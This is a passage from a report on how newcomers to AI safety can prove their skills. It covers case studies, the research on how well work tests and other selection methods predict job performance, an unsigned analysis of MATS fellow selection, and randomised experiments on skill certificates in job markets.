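A newcomer starting now can record the AI's forecast next to their own and explain every large disagreement before the result is known. If they disagree with the AI on 60 questions and are more accurate on those questions overall, they have improved on its forecasts. If they do worse, their notes may still show that they noticed and corrected a mistake, such as assuming that governments meet their own deadlines. The questions they write are also useful evidence, because turning "the government may weaken AI rules" into an event with a date and a clear test requires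 knowing how governments make rules. A policy team can use such a question no matter who forecasts the answer.

### An operations case study

Good operations work often goes unnoticed, as when an event starts on time or a payment arrives. Applicants can show this work by writing a short account of a process they improved, covering the problem, the change, the result and what remains uncertain.

In an invented example, an administrator works for a charity that brings trainees to a three-month course. Trainees often wait weeks for the charity to repay their travel costs, so the administrator reviews the last 60 claims and finds a median wait of 24 days. Of these claims, 24 (40 percent) were missing a document, which staff discovered only when they came to pay.

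The administrator replaces the free-form email with a one-page form that can't be submitted without a receipt and bank details, and arranges for the finance officer to pay all complete claims every Thursday. Over the next three months, the charity receives 52 claims. The median wait falls to nine days, and only six claims, or 12 percent, are missing a document.

The administrator shouldn't take credit for the whole 15-day improvement, because the charity also hired a part-time bookkeeper in the second month, which may explain part of it. The administrator therefore looks at the first month separately and finds that the median wait had already fallen to 14 days. The new form and the weekly payments probably account for much of the improvement, although that month had only 15 claims. The case study also mentions that the charity mistakenly paid two claims twice because the trainees had used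 both the old email address and the new form.

The most persuasive detail may be that a colleague ran the process for two weeks from written instructions while the administrator was away. AI safety organisations particularly need this kind of documentation. One participant in the generalist study had joined a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made decisions, and had to piece that together by contacting former employees one by one.

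A hiring manager can read such an account in five minutes and ask why the administrator chose weekly payments. But the account doesn't show how the applicant would behave if a speaker cancelled, a visa application failed and the caterer didn't turn up on the same day. A work test can simulate some of that by giving candidates an hour to deal with 15 competing requests.

The same structure would suit Marais's unpaid projects. In one, Marais redesigned a website to persuade more visitors to sign up, and rebuilt it in a way that made it cheaper to host. An employer would learn more from the share of visitors who signed up before and after the redesign, and from the monthly hosting bill, than from pictures of the new pages.

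### Adapting material for another audience

BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organisations want a communications lead with a record of good content tailored to specific audiences, a public profile that reflects it, and experience of managing large budgets and timelines. A newcomer can demonstrate the first by adapting something written for one audience to suit another.

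People who speak languages other than English have an advantage here. Khvostov points out that much AI safety material assumes familiarity with American or British careers and with the culture of effective altruism and LessWrong, so even a fluent translation can confuse its readers. Someone who adapts this material can show how they handled the problem by publishing notes on the hardest passages. The notes below are for an invented Brazilian edition of an English guide to AI risk.

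| English guide | Difficulty in Brazil | Solution | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | *Segurança* means both safety and security, so readers may expect advice about hackers | Explain it as "preventing serious harm from AI" before using the short term | Brevity |
| "Write to your representative" | Each state elects at least eight federal deputies, and none represents a single local district | List the deputies on the committee that deals with technology | The sense that one politician answers to the reader |
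| "California law protects staff who report dangers" | The law doesn't protect staff at a company in São Paulo | Have a Brazilian lawyer write a replacement paragraph | A simple answer, since the protection depends on the case |

The notes have to be in English as well as Portuguese, because the hiring manager in London or San Francisco probably can't read the guide. Without English notes, the manager can see only that the applicant has produced 20 pages in another language. A second bilingual person could translate a few key passages back into English so the manager can compare them with the original.

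The adapter should also check whether readers understand the guide. Suppose they ask ten people to explain the first draft in their own words, and four think it is about protecting personal data. After the adapter rewrites the introduction, only one of ten new readers thinks so. With so few people, the improvement could be due to chance, but the adapter has found a specific misunderstanding and tried to fix it. They couldn't have learned this from download figures, which include people who misunderstood the guide.

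### When the best work is confidential

Experienced applicants often can't show their best work. A civil servant's memos belong to the government, and a personnel manager's hardest cases involve named employees. Sharing this work with an employer would demonstrate skill, but it would also show that the applicant can't keep a confidence, which is a serious fault in someone who may handle unpublished research or staff complaints.

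The applicant should first check what their contract and any secrecy law allow, and ask the former employer in writing if the answer isn't clear. Some governments require former officials to submit some writing for review before publication. If the applicant is allowed to describe the work in general terms, they can leave out names and use rough figures. "A public body with several thousand staff" may be safe even if "the health ministry's Northern office in 2023" isn't. But details that are harmless alone can together identify an organisation, especially in a small country, so someone who knows the field should read the description and try to guess the organisation.

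A second option is to do similar work again with public or invented material. Someone who managed a hospital's response to a data breach could write a response plan for a fictional clinic, with a timetable for the first 48 hours, a list of who decides what, and a sample message to patients. A former ministerial adviser could use the format from their old job to write a two-page memo on a current public consultation. The new document shows the skill but not the past achievement.

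The applicant needs a witness to confirm the achievement itself. A former manager may be able to say that the applicant led the response and that it went well, without describing the breach. If the employer doesn't know the manager, an official email address and a specific account of the applicant's role make the confirmation more credible. It also helps if the applicant says plainly what they can't provide, as in "I can't share the report, but my former director can confirm that I wrote it."

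### Should everyone write publicly?

People kept advising Marais to write publicly about AI safety to show commitment, clear thinking and initiative. Marais doubts that this is a good use of most people's time, particularly if they specialise in operations. West, from the hiring side, agrees and would instead advise applicants to show that they have already done well at the kind of work they want, which for most jobs isn't writing. West makes an exception for recruiting, where an essay on how to recruit may be one of the better ways to show skill, because a recruiter's results are hard for outsiders to see.

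The original advice is sound for communications jobs, since public writing is a sample of the work. It is also reasonable for policy research, but less so for some government jobs. One adviser on American policy careers warns that people who want to work for politicians or think tanks should be careful about how they present themselves online, and should first earn trust by working well on the agenda they are given. It still matters to be known in Washington, but often by a small group of people who can vouch for you. A consultation response or a memo sent to a few specialists may suit these applicants better than a series of provocative essays.

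For operations roles, an essay on AI risk can show commitment and some knowledge of the field, which some employers put first, but it is almost no evidence that the author can run a budget. A few hours on a case study would usually help more than months of weekly posts, and a case study about an AI safety project can also show some commitment.

"Build something" can be equally unhelpful advice. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a professional with ten years' experience in product development who was told to show initiative this way, but found nobody who could say what kind of project would count or whom to work with. Before starting, an applicant could send one employer a two-sentence description of the project and ask whether it resembles work the team needs. Many employers won't answer, but a short question takes less of their time than an unsolicited 20-page plan.

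Some employers prefer seeing people work to reading about it. An organiser of AI safety educational programmes says that many of the team's best people began as volunteers who got things done, and that the team now holds volunteer days partly to find more of them. These days mostly benefit people who live nearby and have a free Saturday. People in other countries would need remote tasks, such as checking a registration system before an event opens or turning a recorded workshop into a guide for the next organiser.

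## Do tests and work samples predict who will do good work?

AI safety employers tend to trust work tests, even when they disagree about much else in hiring. Psychologists have studied such tests in other industries since the early 1900s by comparing people's scores with their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) combined 85 years of this research to estimate the predictive validity of 19 selection methods, which is the correlation between scores at selection and performance at work. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Work tests, which psychologists call "work sample tests", had the highest validity, at 0.54.

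If scores and performance follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.54 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will do the job better 68 percent of the time. That falls to 61 percent at a validity of 0.33 and 50 percent at 0.

Employers with many applicants gain more than these odds suggest. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the average gain in output per hire by multiplying the validity, the standard deviation of output, and the number of standard deviations by which the people hired outscored the average applicant. They put the standard deviation of output in professional and managerial jobs at 48 percent of average output. The top-scoring tenth of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. At a validity of 0.54, they would produce about 45 percent more than people hired at random (0.54 × 48 × 1.75). At 0.33, the gain would be about 28 percent.

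### Why the figure for work tests fell

Later research supports the lower figure. Hunter and Hunter (1984) reported the 0.54 in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* but left no record of which studies they had used. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) found serious problems in the older evidence. An influential early review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of a group, which exaggerates a correlation. In others, the person who rated the employees' work had also run the test or knew the scores, and six such results had an average correlation of 0.69.

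Roth and colleagues left such studies out and found an average correlation of 0.26, which they raised to 0.33 to allow for errors in the measures of job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the same estimate when it revised the whole ranking.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
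| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues' ratings | 0.49 | Not revised |
| Scored accounts of past achievements | 0.45 | Not revised |
| Work trial | 0.44 | Not revised |
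| Reference check | 0.26 | Not revised |

Sackett and colleagues had too little information to revise the last four figures. They lowered nearly every figure they did revise, so these four are probably too high.

### Range restriction

The figure for cognitive ability tests fell for a different reason. Researchers had long made a mistake in correcting for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when they can observe only the people who passed selection. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it poorly predicts which professional players score most, because almost all of them are tall.

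Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the half with the highest scores. The standard deviation of scores among the people hired is only 0.60 of what it was among the applicants. If u is that ratio and r is the correlation among all applicants, the correlation among the people hired is

r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)), or about 0.25.

Researchers can reverse this calculation and recover the 0.40 if they know how much the range has narrowed. They usually don't know this, because few studies record the scores of rejected applicants.

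Schmidt and Hunter's old estimate of 0.51 for cognitive ability came from a set of 515 American studies, mostly of people already in their jobs. They used the result for moderately complex jobs, where the average raw correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same people, and this error in the ratings makes the raw correlation lower than the true one. The original analysis corrected for this by dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60, the assumed reliability of the ratings, which gave 0.36. A second correction, based on the assumption that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, raised the estimate to 0.51.

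Sackett and colleagues accept the adjustment for errors in the ratings but reject the one for range restriction. The employers had chosen these people without the test, by interview for example, and people who interview well can have high or low test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the original selection method has a correlation of 0.50 or less with the test, and the employer hires more than one applicant in ten, the spread of test scores shrinks by no more than a tenth. For the 1.5 figure to be right, the correlation would have to be at least 0.80. So they dropped this correction and, after adding other studies, arrived at an estimate of 0.31. They admit they made the same mistake in their own earlier research and teaching.

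Researchers Oh, Le and Roth have replied that range restriction can still matter in studies of existing employees. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues answer that they support correcting for it when researchers have the information to do so. Their own alternative calculations, which assume some range restriction, raise the estimates only to between 0.34 and 0.36 for cognitive ability tests and to 0.36 for work tests.

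Newer evidence makes the old figure for cognitive ability look even less likely. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts the figure at 0.23. One proposed reason is that jobs now depend more on teamwork and less on individual output in factories.

### What carries over to AI safety hiring

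The revised ranking favours methods that resemble the job, such as structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work tests. Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve their job knowledge and practical skills through study more easily than their general cognitive ability. This helps newcomers, although these methods work only for people who already have some of the skills.

Work tests also give fairly consistent results, with validity above 0.21 in about nine settings out of ten. Structured interviews have a higher average, but their validity varies much more, from about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80 percent of settings. Much of that variation probably comes from how carefully employers design the interviews. Across combinations of up to five common methods, the average validity was 0.47 with the revised figures, compared with 0.51 before, so the lower estimates for single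 methods make relatively little difference to a well-designed hiring process that combines them.

Work tests don't eliminate score gaps between racial groups. In American data, White people scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work tests. The gap was 0.79 for cognitive ability tests and 0.23 for structured interviews. An employer who replaces a reasoning test with a work test should still check which applicants the work test screens out.

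Little of this research applies to artifacts, because the work samples it covers were standardised tests with expert-designed scoring. Of the 54 studies behind the 0.33, 53 tested existing employees, who had less reason than applicants to prepare or cheat. The closest thing to a portfolio in the table is the scored account of past achievements, in which applicants describe what they did and trained readers grade it. Its 0.45 is encouraging for someone writing an operations case study, but it is one of the old figures nobody has rechecked.

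Colleagues' ratings (0.49) predicted good work much better than reference checks (0.26). This fits AI safety employers' preference for people they or trusted colleagues have worked with. In an ordinary reference check, the applicant chooses the referee, who usually has little reason to be critical.

### An unsigned analysis of MATS applications

AI safety has one data set that could test some of this directly. *MATS fellow selection* compares MATS applicants' scores and backgrounds with what happened to them, using records from five cohorts. It is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. It uses application records and mentors' ratings that only someone with access to MATS's internal data could have had, and it recommends changes to MATS's next selection round. But it is not on MATS's website, and there is no sign that MATS has published or endorsed it, so its conclusions are those of an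 unknown analyst. Notes about errors fixed "during the run" suggest that software, possibly an AI agent, did much of the work. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are safer to rely on.

MATS changed its process for the summer 2026 cohort. Until then, each stream, meaning a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda, had reviewed its own applicants. In 2026, MATS first scored everyone centrally and sent only some of them on to the streams. The analysis gives the numbers in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

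| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a stream, such as an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came before any mentor had read the applications. A language model graded applicants' materials, and for the empirical track a formula combined the grades, weighting research skills at 50 percent, technical skills at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. The formula also multiplied the research grade by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring field and 0.60 for experience in a distant one. If two applicants each had a grade of 4 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience would finish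 with 4.0, and the one from a distant field, such as biology, would finish with 3.2, a fifth lower.

The formula predicted well which applicants the streams would rank. In the whole empirical pool, a random ranked applicant outscored a random unranked one 82 percent of the time. Among people who had reached the streams, the figure was 68 percent, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* Part of the drop is due to range restriction, because the weakest scorers had already been eliminated. The 82 percent is also somewhat circular, since people the formula eliminated generally had no chance of being ranked.

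### Referees from inside the field

Applicants to the summer 2026 cohort could name up to two referees. An AI tool sorted the referees by the kind of organisation they worked for. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often streams ranked applicants who had each kind of referee with how often they ranked applicants who didn't.

| Referee's organisation | Applicants with one | Ranked, with one | Ranked, without one |
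|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The written summary describes government referees as a disadvantage, but in the table people who had one did better than people who didn't.

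Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely as others to make a ranked list. The table can't show how much of this difference the referees caused. Many of these applicants had presumably worked in the field already and had more relevant skills, and mentors could read the references when choosing. But 140 of the 189 ranked applicants, about three-quarters, had no such referee, which is more encouraging for outsiders.

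*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows with and without a referee at an AI safety organisation. It uses the cohort before summer 2026 because the summer 2026 cohort had no mentor ratings when the analysis appeared. The 32 fellows with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. MATS's central reviewers had also scored these fellows' applications. In the 59 cases with complete data, the reviewers' scores accounted for 18.3 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, and the figure was still 18.3 percent after adding whether the fellow had such a referee.

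Once a reviewer had read the application, knowing where the referee worked did not help predict how the fellow would do. Reviewers may already have noticed the strengths that the referee's employer would suggest, since one of their scores was for motivation to work on AI safety. If this holds in other cohorts, selectors who read applications carefully have little reason to give extra credit for the referee's employer.

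But the test was crude, because it recorded only where the referee worked, not what they wrote. A detailed, frank assessment from a trusted supervisor counted the same as two polite lines from an acquaintance if both referees worked at AI safety organisations. So the result doesn't contradict employers who value calibrated references. Fellows with a referee in university AI research were rated about half a point lower than the rest. This fits employers' complaints about professors' letters, but could easily be chance in a group of 86.

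### The coding test

MATS had applicants to several cohorts take a standard programming test from CodeSignal, which sells skills assessments to employers. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026.

| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
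|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high coding scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but their mentors rated them no more highly than fellows with lower scores. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

Each cohort is small, but combining the three correlations gives about −0.09, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a strong positive correlation. Among admitted fellows, coding scores were at best a very weak guide to mentors' ratings.

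The test may still be useful for choosing among applicants. In the disputed studies of cognitive ability, employers hadn't used the test to hire, so range restriction was probably slight. MATS, by contrast, used the coding test and admitted few people. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum comment written on MATS's behalf, reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Almost nobody with a very poor coding score and nothing to make up for it became a fellow, so there are almost no mentor ratings for such people.

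Selecting on several qualities at once makes the problem worse. In an invented programme, coding skill and research judgement are unrelated among applicants, and their correlations with later performance are 0.30 and 0.50. The programme adds the two scores and admits the top tenth. An applicant with a mediocre coding score needs excellent judgement to get in, while a brilliant programmer can get in with less. Among the people admitted, the correlation between coding and performance falls to about −0.05. The programme's records would look like MATS's, even though coding helps people do the work and the test measures it well.

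The more detailed ratings give some support to this explanation. Mentors rated fellows on research skill in their subject, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. Coding scores correlated negatively with commitment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS may have admitted weaker programmers when they were unusually committed, which is a likelier reason than programming skill making people less committed. The numbers are small, though, and the analysis doesn't correct for range restriction.

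The same pattern appears in other selective programmes. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American students training to be both doctors and researchers, who had also all passed a demanding selection process. None of the measures in the students' applications predicted how they did on the programme or how much research they did later, even when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths.

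Judging by the MATS data, when two applicants are both strong enough to be admitted, the one with the higher coding score is not a noticeably better choice, so the score is a poor tie-breaker. It is unknown whether the score works as a minimum requirement. To find out, MATS could give the test and keep the scores hidden until the fellowship ends, or admit a few randomly chosen low scorers and compare their ratings with those of the other fellows.

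The summer 2026 round contained a small step in this direction. MATS sent 14 people to the streams because of their coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. They ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest overall scores who had advanced in the normal way. That suggests the coding test found some people whom the main formula had missed, but it shows only that mentors wanted them, and 14 is a tiny group. The test that summer was a customised version, and across the whole final-stage pool for the empirical track it added almost nothing to the formula's predictions, according to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*

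### Publications and other predictors

The most consistent predictor was an applicant's publication record, as scored by MATS's central reviewers. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* calls it the clearest signal to keep, because it was associated with both mentors' ratings and whether fellows later published. However, reviewers gave this score in only two of the three cohorts with mentor ratings, the eighth and ninth. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that no single feature was a consistently strong predictor in all three cohorts.

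The link with later papers is also less impressive than it looks. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model using several features of the application gave fellows who went on to publish a higher score than fellows who didn't in 72 to 78 percent of comparisons. But the analyst tested the model on the same people used to build it, which overstates its accuracy, and the groups had only 21 to 87 fellows. Members of the latest cohort had only about six months to publish. People who have published before are also likely to publish again for reasons other than ability, such as helpful co-authors or a habit of writing up results.

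For newcomers, this is still the closest the MATS data comes to a test of work samples. Reviewers' judgement of applicants' papers was at least as useful as anything else in the application. Nobody has done the same test for unpublished write-ups, code repositories or self-directed evaluations, which are what most people outside universities can show.

All the application features together accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34 percent in the eighth and 26 percent in the ninth. (The last two figures contradict the written summary, which puts the share below 25 percent in every cohort.) Even these figures overstate how well the features predict ratings, because a model that uses up to nine features to describe about 60 people would account for around 15 percent of the variation if the features were random numbers. The seventh cohort's model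 used fewer features and did no better than chance.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from things no application could show, such as whether the mentor and fellow got on or whether the project was good. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors scored four qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that an overall impression influenced all four. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts while competition for places grew, although the forum comment says that mentors' ratings have consistently risen. If they have stayed flat, mentors may be comparing fellows with one another, so a stronger cohort doesn't get higher ratings.

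### Testing research taste

A different kind of test is meant to measure research judgement directly. In summer 2026, many empirical streams asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and MATS graded the answers. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took this test.

| Grade | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
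| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

The remaining 24, whom MATS flagged for misusing AI, scored about as well as the top group, but streams ranked only three of them.

The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the main formula among the same people. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so the test seems to measure something that CV-based grades miss. That would help people with good judgement and an unfamiliar background. Using both scores predicted the choices slightly better than using the formula alone, though the improvement could be due to chance.

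However, being ranked is not the same as doing good research. Mentors seem to have known the test results when they chose, and if they took the grades seriously, high scorers would have done better in the selection even if the test measured nothing of value. The coding test also predicted admission, but its scores had no visible relationship with mentors' ratings.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream with its own five-hour research engineering test, which MATS had not designed. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's overall score and the results of the 87 applicants who completed the test. The correlation for the customised coding test was slightly higher, at 0.15, but both figures are compatible with no relationship or a modest one. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction again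 makes it impossible to say how the two scores would compare among all 2,203 applicants.

Mentors in different streams also look for different skills. In the summer data, interpretability mentors appeared to give most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems appeared to give more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A single score for everyone is therefore a compromise, and an applicant with uneven skills may do much better with one stream than with another.

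### What MATS uses now

According to the MATS website, applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. The general application asks about people's backgrounds and requires short written responses, two of them about 200 to 600 words long. It also includes a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems, which MATS says requires no special preparation.

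A short reasoning test resembles the cognitive ability tests whose estimated validity Sackett and colleagues lowered after correcting an error. They add that these tests have long been very strong predictors of how well people learn in training, although nobody has yet rechecked those results for the same error. A fellowship is partly training, so a short reasoning test may suit MATS better than an employer hiring an experienced researcher.

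Applicants to the empirical track who pass this stage take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. MATS has kept a coding test despite the recommendation in the unsigned analysis. The longer task may be closer to real research engineering than the earlier test was, but MATS hasn't published evidence on how well it predicts performance. Applicants to the other six tracks go straight to choosing streams.

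Mentors then review the applications to their streams, often using their own interviews and work tests, and rank the applicants they want. A final matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences. Applicants name two referees at the start, but MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in the second stage. Someone with no contacts in the field can therefore complete the reasoning test before MATS contacts their referees.

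The summer 2026 fellowship has finished, so MATS should now have mentors' ratings for people who took the research-taste test. Comparing those ratings with the test scores would be the first check on whether the test predicts good research in addition to mentors' choices, though again only among the people MATS admitted.

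## Does proof of skill get outsiders hired?

A work sample can be a good guide to someone's ability and still not get them a job. Nobody in AI safety seems to have run an experiment that gives proof of skill to some randomly chosen newcomers and checks whether they find more work than the rest. Economists have run such experiments in other labour markets, mostly with young people who had little experience and few contacts.

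### Certificates that employers could trust

*Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (Carranza, Garlick and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers worked in Johannesburg with Harambee, a social enterprise that tests young job-seekers and matches them with employers. The 6,891 participants took six tests of general skills such as communication, numeracy and planning. Nearly all had finished secondary school, but only 9 percent had ever held a long-term job. The researchers gave 2,247 of them a certificate showing whether they had come in the top, middle or bottom third on each test. The certificate included their name and identity number and the logos of Harambee and the World Bank. A control group of 2,274 people didn't learn their results.

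Three to four months later, 36 percent of the people with certificates were working, compared with 31 percent of the control group. The certificate group's average weekly earnings were 34 percent higher, mainly because more of them had jobs. Another 2,114 people received their results on a plain sheet without a name or logo. They too judged their own strengths more accurately and applied for more suitable jobs, but their employment rate was only one percentage point higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the 15 hiring managers interviewed beforehand would have considered the plain sheet credible.

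The logos alone didn't help much either. The 254 people who received a branded certificate without their results saw about a quarter as much improvement in their work and pay, and that improvement might have been chance. Employers seem to have needed both the results and a reason to believe them.

Like the plain sheet, a newcomer's self-published evaluation of an AI model has a name and a result on it, but no trusted organisation vouches for it. But readers can check the work directly, which nobody could do with a score for planning.

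Most people with a good certificate still did not find work. Participants included their certificate in an average of about seven applications each, which led to roughly one job offer for every nine people.

The benefits of proving one's skills can last. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymity or Distance?*, compared two kinds of help for young people in Addis Ababa, using a representative sample of more than 3,000. One group could reclaim bus fares up to three times a week for trips to the city centre, where employers advertise jobs. Another group attended a workshop on presenting their skills to employers and received certificates of their test results. Eight months later, both groups were more likely than the control group to have a formal job. After four years, the effect of the fare refunds had disappeared, but the workshop group was earning 25 percent more than the control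 group. The workshop cost $18.20 per person and raised wages by an average of $10 a month.

The workshop combined certificates with coaching, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. People whose marks put them in a higher band on the certificate seemed to earn more than people just below the boundary. This suggests that the certificates mattered, but the estimate is imprecise. The bus fares helped people look for more jobs, whereas the workshop gave employers better information about each applicant. A newcomer to AI safety who sends out twice as many applications with the same CV is doing something closer to what the bus fares made possible.

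Employers also have to see the proof. *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) studied people who had just earned an online course certificate from Coursera and who either came from a developing country or had no degree. Half of them, chosen at random, received messages encouraging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a way to do it in two clicks. Among the roughly 40,000 people whose profiles the researchers could follow, the messages raised the share who displayed their certificate by 2.8 percentage points and the share who reported a new job within about a year from 17 to 18 percent. Everyone in both groups had already earned the certificate, so this small gain came just from making it easier to find.

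### Who gained most

Proof of skill helped most when employers had little other information about an applicant. In Johannesburg, the certificate's effect on employment was 7.6 points larger for people whose background gave them a below-average chance of finding work. In the Addis Ababa control group, people who had once had a permanent job earned 34 percent more than people who hadn't, but this gap disappeared among those who attended the workshop. The Coursera messages also helped less employable people more.

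Two experiments in Poland come closest to the situation in AI safety, because the participants were trying to enter a competitive technical field, many of them from other careers. Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, tested two programmes for women who wanted jobs in technology. In one, which ran online and cost $15 per person, participants built a portfolio through six assignments designed with industry and finished with a complete project, such as a design for a mobile app, that they could show to employers. In the other, senior women in technology met participants individually for four months and introduced them to hiring managers. Both programmes had more applicants than places, so the researchers chose participants at random.

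| | Portfolio programme | Mentoring programme |
|---|---|---|
| Had a technology job after a year without the programme | 27% | 46% |
| Increase due to the programme | 11 points | 15 points |
| 95 percent interval for the increase | About 2 to 20 points | About 4 to 26 points |
| Change in LinkedIn connections | None detected | 53 more |
| Gained most | Women with under five years' experience | Women with longer careers |

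The gap between 11 and 15 points doesn't show that mentoring works better, because mentors had picked promising candidates before the random draw, so the two groups differed. The portfolio programme also gave participants practice, so some of its effect may have come from improving their skills rather than from helping them prove those skills.

The portfolio programme's effect was 28 points larger for women with less than five years' experience than for more experienced women, while the mentoring programme's effect was 20 points larger for experienced women. Mentoring also raised employment by 26 points in small towns and only 3 points in Warsaw, although that difference could be due to chance. The portfolio programme worked about equally well everywhere.

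If AI safety is similar, a public project helps most at the start of a career. A 45-year-old hospital manager in a provincial city already has a record, and may need an introduction more than further evidence of skill. For people in mid-career, the usual advice to build something may therefore address a smaller problem than their lack of connections.

### New jobs, or the same jobs for different people

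A certificate may help an applicant just because the other applicants don't have one. To test this, Carranza and colleagues sent real CVs to 998 vacancies, four to each. A CV with a certificate was about 11 percent more likely than the others to lead to an interview if it was the only one of the four with a certificate, but it had no advantage if three of the four had one. Both results are only borderline statistically significant, but they are a reason for caution in AI safety, where thousands of newcomers are hearing the same advice about how to prove their skill.

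Carranza and colleagues still doubt that people with certificates mostly took jobs from others. Employers differed in which skills they wanted most, so the certificates could help each employer find suitable people without all of them competing for the same few. But the researchers couldn't observe what happened to job-seekers outside the experiment.

In Uganda, skill certificates mainly changed who worked where. Bassi and Nansamba (2021), in *Screening and Signalling Non-Cognitive Skills*, arranged more than 1,200 job interviews between small firms and young people who had just finished vocational training. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Disclosing Soft Skills Certificates at Recruitment*, 787 workers and 422 firms took part. In a random half of the interviews, both sides saw a certificate rating the worker on qualities such as trustworthiness, creativity and attendance. Over the next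 two years, workers with certificates were no more likely to have a job, but those who were employed earned 11 percent more and were more likely to work for the more capable managers.

In Bassi and Nansamba's model of the market, certificates reduce weaker workers' chances at the best firms, which might otherwise have hired them by mistake. The experiment couldn't show this directly, because participation was voluntary and participants had above-average skills.

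Trying out beginners may create jobs as well as redistribute them. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each either a detailed or a brief public review. Both being hired and receiving a detailed review substantially improved workers' chances of later employment. According to Bassi and Nansamba's summary of the experiment, the extra information increased total hiring.

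Pallais explains why employers don't do this often enough on their own. An employer who tries out a beginner pays for the trial, but if the results are public, every other employer can use them for free. This problem is probably worse in AI safety, where a trial takes a senior researcher's time. A small nonprofit might supervise an unknown person for three months and find that they are excellent, then lose them to a better-paying company.

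### How far this applies to AI safety

AI safety employers also have many applicants and little trustworthy information about outsiders, so credible proof of skill probably helps there too. The Johannesburg certificates are encouraging because they worked in a country where more than half of firms prefer to recruit through referrals, according to research that Carranza and colleagues cite.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI safety. A manager can read six test results in a minute, while an AI safety project may take an expert an afternoon to assess. The experiments mostly involved entry-level jobs, and AI safety has few of those. In all of them, participants earned their certificates, reviews or portfolios before AI tools could do much of a beginner's project.

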